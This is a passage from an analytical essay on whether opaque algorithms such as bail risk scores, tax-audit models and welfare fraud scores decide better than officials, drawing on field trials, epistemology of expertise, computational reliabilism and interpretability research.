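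No group of defendants had their bail set by the score alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still put limits on how well it would have done, because the comparison depends only on cases where the judge and the score disagreed. Without the score, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail. Suppose that 20 of them committed a violent crime. The judge was wrong about those 20, and the score would have been wrong about the other 175. The judge also required cash bail from 89 people for whom the score recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on one. But even if the judge was wrong about all 89, the judge would have made 109 mistakes and the score 175.

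If 65 of the 195 had committed some new crime, the same reasoning would not show whether the judge or the score made fewer mistakes. The judge would have made 65 mistakes to the score's 219 if the judge was right about all 89 of the others, but 154 to the score's 130 if the judge was wrong about all 89. The actual results follow this pattern. Ben-Michael and colleagues report in a 2024 preprint of the paper that the score alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about violent crime. For new crime of any kind, the published analysis clearly favours the judge only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who offends. No weighting that the researchers tried clearly favoured the score.

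This was partly because the score was harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of the hearings where the judge did not see it, while the judge required bail in about 25% of them. Few defendants commit a violent crime before trial (about 5% in this sample), so when the outcome measured is violent crime, almost any demand for bail counts as a mistake, and a court that never required bail would look very accurate. The score might have done better if the county had set the second formula to recommend bail less often, so the result is stronger evidence against the recommendation than against the risk ratings behind it.

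But people with high and low ratings for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report. In the full trial, 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the score was available and 27% when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Making the score available also did not change the number of days people spent in jail before trial or the measures of racial fairness.

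Danser and colleagues suggest that the score may have been poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. They also suggest that bail made little difference to how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would commit a crime or miss court on a signature bond but not if they had to post bail. If so, using even perfect predictions to set bail could have done little to reduce crime or missed court dates.

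The Dane County trial does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, because they simulated a stronger model that replaced the judge's decision, whereas the Dane County judges saw a simple score and could ignore it. The trial is still a reason not to assume that a gain in a simulation will appear in a courtroom. It tested only one score in one county, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi know of no earlier field trial of this kind on judges.

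### How predictable are people?

Accuracy can be a misleading way to rate a risk score. If 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that predicts nobody will is right 95% of the time but identifies none of those who do. Researchers therefore often use the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

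According to the reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, six tools for pretrial decisions had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Sentencing tools ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. If we pair someone who has the predicted outcome, such as reoffending, with someone who doesn't, a tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks the wrong person as riskier in three out of ten pairs. This is clearly better than chance and may be better than many judges, but such a tool still can't reliably predict what a particular person will do.

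A more complex model would not necessarily do much better. Evidence is mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods. Machine learning helps most with rich data that contain complicated patterns, as images and long texts do, but a criminal risk file usually contains little more than age, criminal record, current charges and employment. Most tools in use are still fairly simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working example of advanced machine learning in this field, a system used by Pennsylvania's parole board.

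Some prediction errors may be unavoidable, however complete a person's file is. Whether a released man misses court can depend on events after the assessment, such as an argument or a bus that doesn't come. Researchers cannot easily tell how much of the error comes from such events and how much from poor data, so today's limit on accuracy may not be permanent. But the current limit means that an official should not treat "high risk" as a fact about the person.

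The measured outcome may also differ from the one that matters. Many studies count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, but many crimes go unreported, and arrests depend partly on where police look for crime. A model could get better at predicting arrests in heavily policed districts without getting better at predicting crime. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure because the court itself records them.

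### Language models

Risk scores estimate only what their designers built them to estimate. A large language model can take written instructions and give a reasoned decision, which looks much more like an official's work. A judge in Colombia has already asked ChatGPT questions in a case about an autistic boy's medical expenses.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested one such model on the Dane County cases. They told Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, to act as a judge and weigh the danger of needless jailing against the three risks that the PSA measures. For each defendant, they gave it the PSA's twelve inputs and asked for a decision with an explanation. In every group the researchers examined, the model would have required bail from considerably more people who did not need it than the judge did. It was generally not significantly better than the judge at avoiding the opposite mistake of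 not requiring bail when it was needed.

This result comes from one set of instructions given to Llama 3, which is far behind the models of 2026. The instructions left the model to decide what counted as "too high" a risk, and different wording might have made it more lenient. A newer model could also be better at weighing the facts, but it would still have only the same twelve, while the judge could listen to the lawyers and look at the defendant. If the main limit is missing information, a more intelligent model may not help much unless it also gets better information.

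Forecasting allows another fair comparison, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020) describes a setting in which people and statistical models performed about equally well. People who could tell when a model would be helpful also tended to forecast more accurately. The models were much simpler than today's, so their results do not show how well a current language model forecasts. The link between judging a model and knowing the subject may still hold for newer models, since it resembles the case of the inspector whose overrides helped only when she could recognise the algorithm's mistakes.

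Legal judgments are harder to score than bail decisions or forecasts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review risk assessment partly because the legal correctness of an opinion, or the right amount of damages, is difficult to measure. Researchers can measure how often a language model agrees with human judges, but this treats the judges' answers as correct. When the model disagrees, it may have misread the law or applied it more consistently than the judges did. Someone has to read the arguments to find out which, and competent readers may disagree.

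### Predicting and deciding

Even a perfectly calibrated risk score, one whose 30% predictions come true 30% of the time, does not tell a judge whom to jail. Suppose that jailing someone who would have behaved well is *c* times as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime, and that jail would prevent the crime. If a defendant's risk is *p*, the expected cost of release is *p*, and the expected cost of jail is *c*(1 − *p*). Jailing him is the better choice only if

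$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the judge should jail people whose risk is above 50%. If needless jail is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%, and if it is a quarter as bad, the threshold is 20%. People who agree that a defendant's risk is 60% can therefore disagree about whether to jail him. Records of past cases can't show how the two mistakes should be weighed.

Whether an algorithm decides better than officials depends on what the decisions are meant to achieve. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed a sentencing tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. The legislature had introduced the tool to keep low-risk people out of prison, so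 by that standard the change would have been a success, though a legislature that cared mostly about preventing crime could call it a failure. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their main results by holding either crime or jailing constant, so that almost anyone would count the change as an improvement.

Fairness raises a similar problem. A court might want its score to meet two standards: that a "high risk" label is equally reliable for every group, and that people who would not reoffend have the same chance of getting the label whatever group they belong to. If the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both. In the example below, the score catches 60% of future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it labels high risk do reoffend:

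| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk and would reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Labelled high risk but would not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 40% | 10% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to receive it. Designers can adjust the score to equalise the last row, but the label will then be less reliable for one group than for the other, and choosing between these standards is a moral question.

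Officials may also need to know what effect a decision would have, which a prediction of behaviour can't show on its own. A bail score estimates who will miss court, but a judge needs to know whose behaviour bail would change. In Dane County, that may have been only one defendant in twenty. A tax agency could likewise predict perfectly which bakeries will file late without knowing whether a fine, a reminder or a simpler form would help. To find out, it would have to try them and compare the results.

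## Can results alone show that an opaque algorithm is superior?

An official who cannot follow an algorithm's reasons has to judge it by outward signs, such as its past results or the reputation of its developers. Patients face the same problem when they choose a surgeon, as do jurors when they hear scientists disagree. Philosophers were studying this problem before opaque software became a concern.

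### The novice and the experts

In *Experts*, the epistemologist Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice, his term for a layperson, can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to test the experts against, and she cannot become an expert in time. Goldman thinks her reliance on experts need not be blind, contrary to what the philosopher John Hardwig had said, because she can have her own reasons for thinking that an expert has good reasons, even if she lacks the expert's. He lists five possible sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

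A novice can rarely check an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises belong to the expert's field. But she can watch how two experts argue with each other. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against putting much weight on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

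An opaque score gives an inspector no argument to follow. She cannot object that the bakery also sells coffee and get a reply. The model's developers can answer questions about their data and tests, but they cannot explain why this bakery scored highly either. A chatbot can produce arguments, but Goldman's warning about polish applies to it, since it can write a fluent defence of a wrong answer.

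Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent of one another. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the bakery has evaded tax, and let *X* and *Y* stand for flags from two different models. How far the two flags together should raise the inspector's confidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

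Suppose the first model flags 80% of tax evaders and 20% of honest firms. An evader is then 4 times as likely to be flagged as an honest firm, so if half of all firms evade tax, a flagged firm has an 80% chance of being an evader. If a second model with the same rates makes its mistakes independently and also flags the firm, the ratio rises to 16 and the chance to about 94%. But if the second model flags nine in ten of the firms that the first one flags, whether or not they evade tax, its agreement adds no evidence and the chance stays at 80%.

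Opacity makes it hard for the inspector to tell which of these situations she is in. Two scientists can explain how each reached a conclusion and whether one relied on the other's data. But two companies may sell models that both learned from the agency's old audit files, and an inspector who sees only the flags cannot tell whether the models agree because of real evasion or because of mistakes in the files. She would have to investigate enough of the flagged firms to see how often both models are wrong together.

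Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that agreement without independence sometimes has value, and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's principle looks too strong when a follower has chosen carefully whom to follow. If a second tax agency tried ten models and bought the one the first agency uses, its flags would add no evidence about any particular bakery, but its choice would still be some evidence that the model is good.

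Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered the methods and basic facts of their field. Examiners who cannot follow a model's method can certify only how people built it and how well it performed. Goldman also says a novice can extend her trust from proven experts to the people they have trained. But the successes of a company's old software are weak evidence for a new version, which may have learned different patterns from different data.

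Opacity has less effect on evidence about interests. The algorithm's seller has income to protect, and the agency can find out who paid for the tests without inspecting the model. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts she might consult have it too.

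Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Using them seems to require a novice to check answers she could not have worked out herself, but he argues that an answer can be out of her reach now and obvious later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. If somebody keeps getting such predictions right, the novice can infer that they know something she doesn't, without learning what it is.

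This method works equally well for opaque and transparent sources because the novice doesn't need the expert's reasons. But it works only if the right answer eventually becomes known, which never happens for many public decisions.

### The defendants nobody released

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 600. Of these, 120 miss court or commit a crime, so her failure rate is 20%. An algorithm would also have released 600 people, but the judge released only 450 of them.

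| | People | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 450 | 60 |
| Judge releases, algorithm would detain | 150 | 60 |
| Judge detains, algorithm would release | 150 | unknown |
| Judge and algorithm both detain | 250 | unknown |

If *u* is the number of failures there would have been among the 150 whom only the algorithm would release, the algorithm's failure rate is

$$\frac{60+u}{600}$$

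These people were in jail, so *u* could be anything from 0 to 150, and the algorithm's failure rate anything from 10% to 35%. That rate is lower than the judge's only if fewer than 60 of the 150 would have failed.

The algorithm would detain 150 people whom the judge released and release 150 whom she detained. The first group failed 40% of the time, so the swap is an improvement only if the second group would fail less often than that. They might, because the algorithm rated them as safe, and only about 13% of the other people it rated as safe failed. At that rate, 20 of the 150 would fail, and the algorithm's overall failure rate would be about 13%. But the judge released those others and detained these 150, possibly for a good reason. If she had heard many of them threaten a witness, perhaps half would have failed, and the algorithm's overall failure rate would be 22.5%, worse than hers.

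Collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow the range. With a million defendants in the same proportions, it would still run from 10% to 35%, because the share of missing outcomes would stay the same. The court needs different evidence, which it could get by comparing judges of different leniency, as the bail study did, or by releasing some of the 150 at random. Random release would be hard to defend to anyone those defendants then harmed. A tax agency is in a better position, because it can audit a random sample of the firms that both its inspectors and its algorithm would have left alone. These audits cost money and annoy some honest people, but they put nobody in danger.

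### What reading the algorithm would add

The same gap would exist if the algorithm were transparent. A published list might give a defendant two points for every missed court date and one point for being under 23. Anyone could follow such a list, but it would still be impossible to know what the 150 would have done.

Being able to read the list would still help people judge how worrying the gap is. The judge could see that it omits threats and then check how many of the 150 had made one. If only five had, an obvious reason for distrusting the algorithm would mostly disappear, but if a hundred had, the court should expect many failures. A reader might also notice an error that doesn't show up in the old records, such as points for a box that clerks fill in only after the judge has decided. Readers could also use evidence from elsewhere, since research in other courts on people who have missed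 earlier hearings can support a rule that relies on missed hearings.

Outsiders can learn something about which factors an opaque model depends on. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, describes how auditors can vary a model's inputs and watch how its outputs change, or study whatever outputs they can get if they cannot choose the inputs. For example, an auditor could add a threat to a test file and see whether the score changes. De Laat says that such work is labour-intensive and produces only limited information. Auditors learn about the factors they think to vary, and a model that combines thousands of weak correlations may depend on one that nobody would think to test.

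### When the test measures the wrong thing

A complete record can still mislead if it tracks the wrong outcome. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a well-known example, an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that to estimate how much care the patient needed. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients tended to be sicker than white patients with the same score.

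Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $8,000 next year and the other $5,000, because she has trouble getting appointments. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient as needier, and developers who test it against costs will find no error.

Prejudice can enter in the same way. De Laat gives the example of a university that wants a model to identify applicants who are fit for its courses. If the people who labelled past applicants as "fit" or "unfit" were prejudiced against women, some of the labels are wrong. Developers usually hold back part of their data, perhaps a fifth, to test a model on cases it has not seen. This test can show that a model has merely memorised its training cases, but it cannot reveal the prejudice, because the same people labelled the test cases.

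Juan Durán, a philosopher of computing, discusses an extreme case in *Beyond Transparency: Computational Reliabilism as an Externalist Epistemology of Algorithms* (2026). In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of them showing people with no convictions, and reported that the network was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with the labels assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%.

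The test with random labels is decent evidence that the two sets of photographs differed, but not that the difference had anything to do with criminality. As Durán points out, whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had access only to facial traits.

Opacity matters less here than one might expect, because people choose a model's target and can disclose it even if nobody understands the model. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing patients' scores with their health, without tracing how the algorithm calculated the scores. To find out whether its model predicts evasion or only the kinds of evasion its auditors are good at finding, a tax agency should first ask what outcome the developers used. If the supplier keeps that secret, even a simple model could be as hard to evaluate as an opaque one.

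### After the test

Even a good test of the right outcome provides evidence only about how an algorithm performs under similar conditions. Durán and Jongsma (2021) report in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The two hospitals presumably differ in their patients and treatment practices. Moving data to a new setting can cause a similar problem. De Laat mentions insurers that bought pharmacies' prescription records to predict people's health risks, although the pharmacies had collected them for a different purpose.

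In tax enforcement, the people whom the model scores can also react to it. Suppose 1,000 firms evade tax. The agency audits the 1,000 firms that its algorithm flags and finds that 850 are evaders. Over the next three years, evaders learn which habits attract audits and tell others, and their number doubles to 2,000. The agency again audits 1,000 flagged firms and finds 850 evaders. Its success rate per audit is still 85%, but the share of evaders it catches has fallen from 85% to 42.5%. An agency that audits only flagged firms would find no sign of this fall in its own records, because the algorithm now determines which outcomes the agency sees, as the judge did in the bail example.

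An inspector who knew that a model relied on cash deposits could predict errors as soon as shops stopped taking cash. With an opaque model, the agency has to wait for errors to show up in the results, and it may not be collecting the results that would reveal them.

Danaher points out that people may keep deferring to experts after forgetting why they started. The same could happen with algorithms in an ordinary office without anybody making an obvious mistake. The statistician who ran the trial retires, the supplier replaces the model, and new inspectors learn the software along with the rest of the job. Nobody tells them whose judgments it once outperformed or on what kinds of business.

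If the algorithm were a readable rule, an inspector could at least reread it and ask whether it still made sense. She can't recover the lost reasons that way from an opaque model, so the agency would have to repeat the test.

### Trust without understanding

Defenders of opaque systems can reply that trust has never required so much understanding. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) turned this reply into a theory called computational reliabilism. They were writing about computer simulations, which involve far more steps than a person could check. They compare this difficulty to one in mathematics, where nobody can examine every natural number, yet mathematicians establish truths about all of them using methods such as proof by induction.

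The theory adapts Goldman's process reliabilism, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to simulations. They argue that a researcher can be justified in believing a reliable simulation's results without having followed the steps that produced them.

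To establish that a simulation is reliable, they look to four sources outside it:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build a number of different models of the same system and see whether they all give the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one model.
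- **A history of successes and failures** with the methods used.
- **Expert knowledge**, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself, since it can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a black-box system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose if the system is reliable. Doctors already use MRI scanners they could not fully explain, and people still hold them responsible for how they use the scanners.

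Durán and Jongsma do not conclude that doctors may simply do what a reliable system recommends. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately to be safe, while another may wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both can accept the prediction, but it doesn't settle what they should do.

### The comparison with medicines

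Alex John London compares opaque algorithms to lithium, which doctors prescribe without knowing exactly why it works. The comparison makes the reply more attractive, because it seems unreasonable to demand that we understand a tax model better than a drug people take.

The comparison does show that a good trial can establish that something works without showing how. But drug trials set a high standard of evidence because researchers assign patients at random to the drug or an alternative, which lets them compare how similar people do on each. The court has no such evidence about its 150 detained defendants. Testing a new algorithm on old case files is more like studying a drug using the records of patients whose doctors had prescribed it. The Dane County trial did randomise, and it showed no clear benefit from giving judges the score.

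A drug also remains the same compound from year to year, while a supplier can replace a model overnight. Patients generally want their medicine to work, but tax evaders have good reason to make the algorithm fail. Medical researchers do face the problem of proxies, because a trial may measure blood pressure when patients care about strokes, but they often run longer trials to check whether lowering blood pressure also reduces strokes. The comparison therefore supports trusting opaque algorithms that have passed something like a clinical trial, which few of the algorithms in public use have done.

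### Critics and refinements

On Goldman's original theory, a process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know that it is. Durán and Formanek find this too permissive for science, where researchers should be able to give reasons for trusting their methods. They therefore also require the four sources to be reliable, but admit that they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

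If a tax agency's model happens to be reliable but nobody has tested it, Goldman's original theory might count an inspector's belief in its flags as justified. But she would have no answer if a court asked why she relied on them, so the agency needs evidence of reliability that it can show to other people.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, the philosophers Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They first distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. That distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. If a system is right 95% of the time, whether it is reliable enough for a doctor to believe its results depends partly on what happens to the other 5% of patients, so values affect the decision to believe a result as well as the decision to act on it.

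Durán and Jongsma say in *Response to our reviewers* that several commentators also doubted whether computational reliabilism is a real alternative to transparency. The original article gives some grounds for this doubt, because it presents the theory as not requiring transparency but later calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. It does not explain how these two claims fit together.

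A footnote in the same article describes COMPAS as highly accurate, even though in Dressel and Farid's study COMPAS did no better than untrained people recruited online. The footnote illustrates how a system can gain a reputation for reliability that its results do not support, even among people who have thought carefully about reliability. This is not a flaw in the theory, since applying it would mean looking at the evidence.

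Koskinen objects that some accounts of science deal with opacity, as Durán and Formanek's does, and others with agency when scientists depend on machines, but none deals with both. She also thinks none of them fits easily with the idea that scientists rely on one another through trust.

Another problem is that a system can be right almost always and still make a few serious mistakes that are too rare to matter statistically. Durán credits this point to Paul Humphreys, the philosopher whose definition of opacity he and Formanek had used. Suppose the chemotherapy system gets 999 doses in 1,000 right and makes the other one ten times too large. It is reliable in the sense of being right most of the time, but no hospital should use it without some protection against that one dose.

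Testing is a slow way to find such errors. If a system makes no serious error in *n* independent tests, we can be only 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand tests without a serious error are therefore compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, or 300 dangerous doses for every 100,000 patients. Reading a simple dosing formula might show at once that its doses can never exceed a safe limit. A hospital with an opaque system could get the same assurance by adding a separate check that blocks any dose above the limit, but it would have to foresee which kinds of error to block.

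Durán's 2026 version of the theory deals with some of these problems. He now understands reliability as a tendency to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, so a good past record is not enough. He also sorts the indicators of reliability into three groups: technical performance, including accuracy; how well the system incorporates scientific knowledge of its subject; and whether its results hold up when scientists and others discuss them and try to replicate them. The face classifier does well on technical performance but has no sound basis in what is known about crime.

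A history of failure also counts as evidence. Durán's example is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to prevent harm when the software failed. Durán accepts that indicators can become outdated or conflict, and he has no general account of how to weigh them.

These refinements make the theory more plausible, but they move it further from judging a system by its results. To decide whether a tax model incorporates sound knowledge of evasion, someone has to know what data it uses and what outcome it predicts, even if they cannot follow its calculations. Outside critics need to know this too. The revised theory therefore requires considerable openness about how people built and tested the model.

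### Where tested reliability is enough

Computational reliabilism is right that people can be justified in trusting a system that nobody understands. Suppose a tax office uses an opaque program to read handwritten returns. Clerks can check any sample of its readings against the forms, because the right answer is on the paper regardless of what the office does with the return. They can see whether the program misreads some kinds of handwriting more often than others, and detect any decline in accuracy by checking a new sample each month. They would gain very little from also knowing how the program recognises a 7.

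The theory is less helpful for showing that an algorithm is better than an official. An algorithm that is right 85% of the time is reliable, but an official who is right 90% of the time should not defer to it. To show that an algorithm is better, researchers must compare the two on the same cases, including those in which only one of them would have acted. A high average can also hide poor accuracy on some kinds of cases. A tax model that is right about 98% of 900 restaurants and 60% of 100 bakeries is right about 94.2% of businesses overall, but an inspector who is right about 80% of bakeries should still trust her own judgment about them. The agency can discover this from results alone if it thinks to check bakeries separately. If it doesn't know what the model relies on, it may have little idea which groups to check.

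Results are weakest as evidence when the decision affects the outcome. If a high risk score leads caseworkers to remove a child from home, nobody finds out whether the child would have been harmed there. The agency may also record further reports, rather than actual harm, as the outcome, and closely watched families are likely to be reported more often. A score could then build an excellent record mainly by predicting what the agency will do. Researchers could learn more by randomly deciding which caseworkers see the score and by measuring harm independently, for example through hospital treatment for injuries. Without such evidence, a caseworker who defers to the score because of its track record does not know whether it is better than her judgment.

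## Can explanations make an opaque algorithm checkable?

Checking an algorithm's results leaves gaps in the evidence, and an official may have to make a decision before anyone fills them. Another way to check an algorithm is to make it less opaque, so that the official can examine why it reached its result and judge whether the reasons are good. Developers can build a model simple enough to read, produce an explanation for a complex model afterwards, or have a language model write out its reasoning.

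### One fraud score, explained three ways

Suppose a welfare office wants to know which housing-benefit claims to investigate for fraud, and it has records of past investigations to learn from. One of its claimants is a cleaner who works for three employers. The office could use a short points list and investigate anyone who gets three points or more:

| What the file shows | Points |
|---|---|
| Declared income is over 10% lower than employers' records | 2 |
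| Another adult is registered at the address | 2 |
| The office has overpaid this claimant before | 1 |
| The claimant has moved twice in a year | 1 |

The cleaner gets two points for the income gap and one for an overpayment. Her caseworker can see this in seconds and can then find out that one employer reported her December wages in January, and that the overpayment was the office's mistake.

Machine learning can produce lists like this. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes how in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A program searches for the model *f* with the lowest value of

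$$\frac{\text{number of past cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{number of past cases}}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

Size is the number of conditions in the model, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, a list with four conditions that is wrong in 20% of cases scores 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24. A list with nine conditions that is wrong in 17% scores 0.26, so the search selects the shorter list, which has the lower score. Finding the best list is computationally hard because there are so many possible lists.

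A readable list can still reflect the prejudices of past investigators, but the caseworker can see which factors it leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS, the commercial risk score, does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, and she suspects many don't know this.

Instead of the list, the office might use a model made of several hundred decision trees that vote on each claim. Anyone can follow a single tree from top to bottom, but de Laat explains that no one tree is the important one. To explain the cleaner's score, a second program can make many slightly altered copies of her file, run them through the model, and fit a simple formula to the results. The formula might attribute most of her score to the income gap and some to her having three employers.

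Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If the formula matched the model perfectly, the office could discard the model and use the formula. If the two agree on 90% of claims, the formula gives a different result from the model for 100 of every 1,000 claimants. The office could detect those cases by comparing the two results before it sends a letter. An explanation that matches the model's result but misstates how the model reached it is harder to detect.

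Rudin's example of this is ProPublica's investigation, which accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and included race as a factor. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it. In the welfare office, an analyst might similarly conclude that the score depends on nationality when it really depends on the number of employers. The same kind of mistake could also make a discriminatory model look fair.

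Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much. The office could tell the cleaner that it would not have flagged her if her declared income had been £40 a month higher. This may be true of the model, but it doesn't tell her whether the figure she declared was wrong. In image recognition, explanations often highlight the part of a picture that influenced the result. In Rudin's example, the highlighted areas of a dog photograph look almost the same whether the software is explaining the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

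After-the-fact explanations can still help developers find faults. Researchers discovered that a neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" on the images, which indicates the type of equipment, not the patient's health. Rudin, a critic of these methods, thinks even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this.

Finally, the office could give the cleaner's file to a large language model and ask for a risk rating with reasons. The model might write a clear paragraph about the income gap and the earlier overpayment. The caseworker can check whether those facts are correct, as he could with the points list. But he can't tell from the paragraph whether the model would have given the same rating without them.

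How much this matters depends on what he wants the explanation for. A good reason can justify investigating the cleaner even if the model relied on something else. But to tell whether the model is biased or will work on next year's claims, he needs to know what it relied on.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

If readable models were as accurate as opaque ones, the office would have little reason to explain an opaque one. De Laat holds the older view that developers have gained accuracy by giving up interpretability. He would put interpretability first, even if that made models somewhat less accurate. Danaher also thought there was a trade-off and cited, among other works, a 2015 paper that Rudin co-wrote.

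Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, incomes and past convictions, where she says complex and simple methods often perform about equally well once the data is properly prepared. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models let the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did, and the most accurate models they found were simple.

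Her best-known example is a model with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A long questionnaire also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with about 4% of forms with four answers.

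This comparison counts against COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about complex models in general. COMPAS had already done no better than untrained people recruited online, so matching it is not difficult. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm and that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it, so its opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity. The better evidence is her report that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict reoffending about equally well, across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

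Later research supports this. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, published by Sven Kruschel and colleagues in 2025, compared seven interpretable methods with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. The interpretable models were sums of curves, one for each factor, which take more skill to read than a points list.

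So the welfare office should not assume it needs an opaque model to score a table of incomes and addresses. It might need one to search thousands of scanned letters or free-text case notes, where complex models have a larger advantage. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into models for images too, though she admits it is much harder to define there. Good interpretable models also take more work and skill to build, and the office may not have anyone who can do it.

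### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Even an accurate explanation helps a caseworker only if it lets him tell good recommendations from bad ones. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction, and the model used either two features or eight. All versions of the model gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

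People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate. The study included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that figure in the formula corrected the mistake less than people who could not.

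Information overload seems to be why people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its mistakes. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants got a warning that an apartment had an unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for them. Apparently, people studying the formula had not noticed that the apartment was odd. This is a difficulty for Rudin's approach, because the formula was completely faithful to the model and still did not help people catch the error.

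After-the-fact explanations have had similar results. In earlier studies, people did better with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Explanations could have improved people's accuracy simply by persuading them to agree with the AI.

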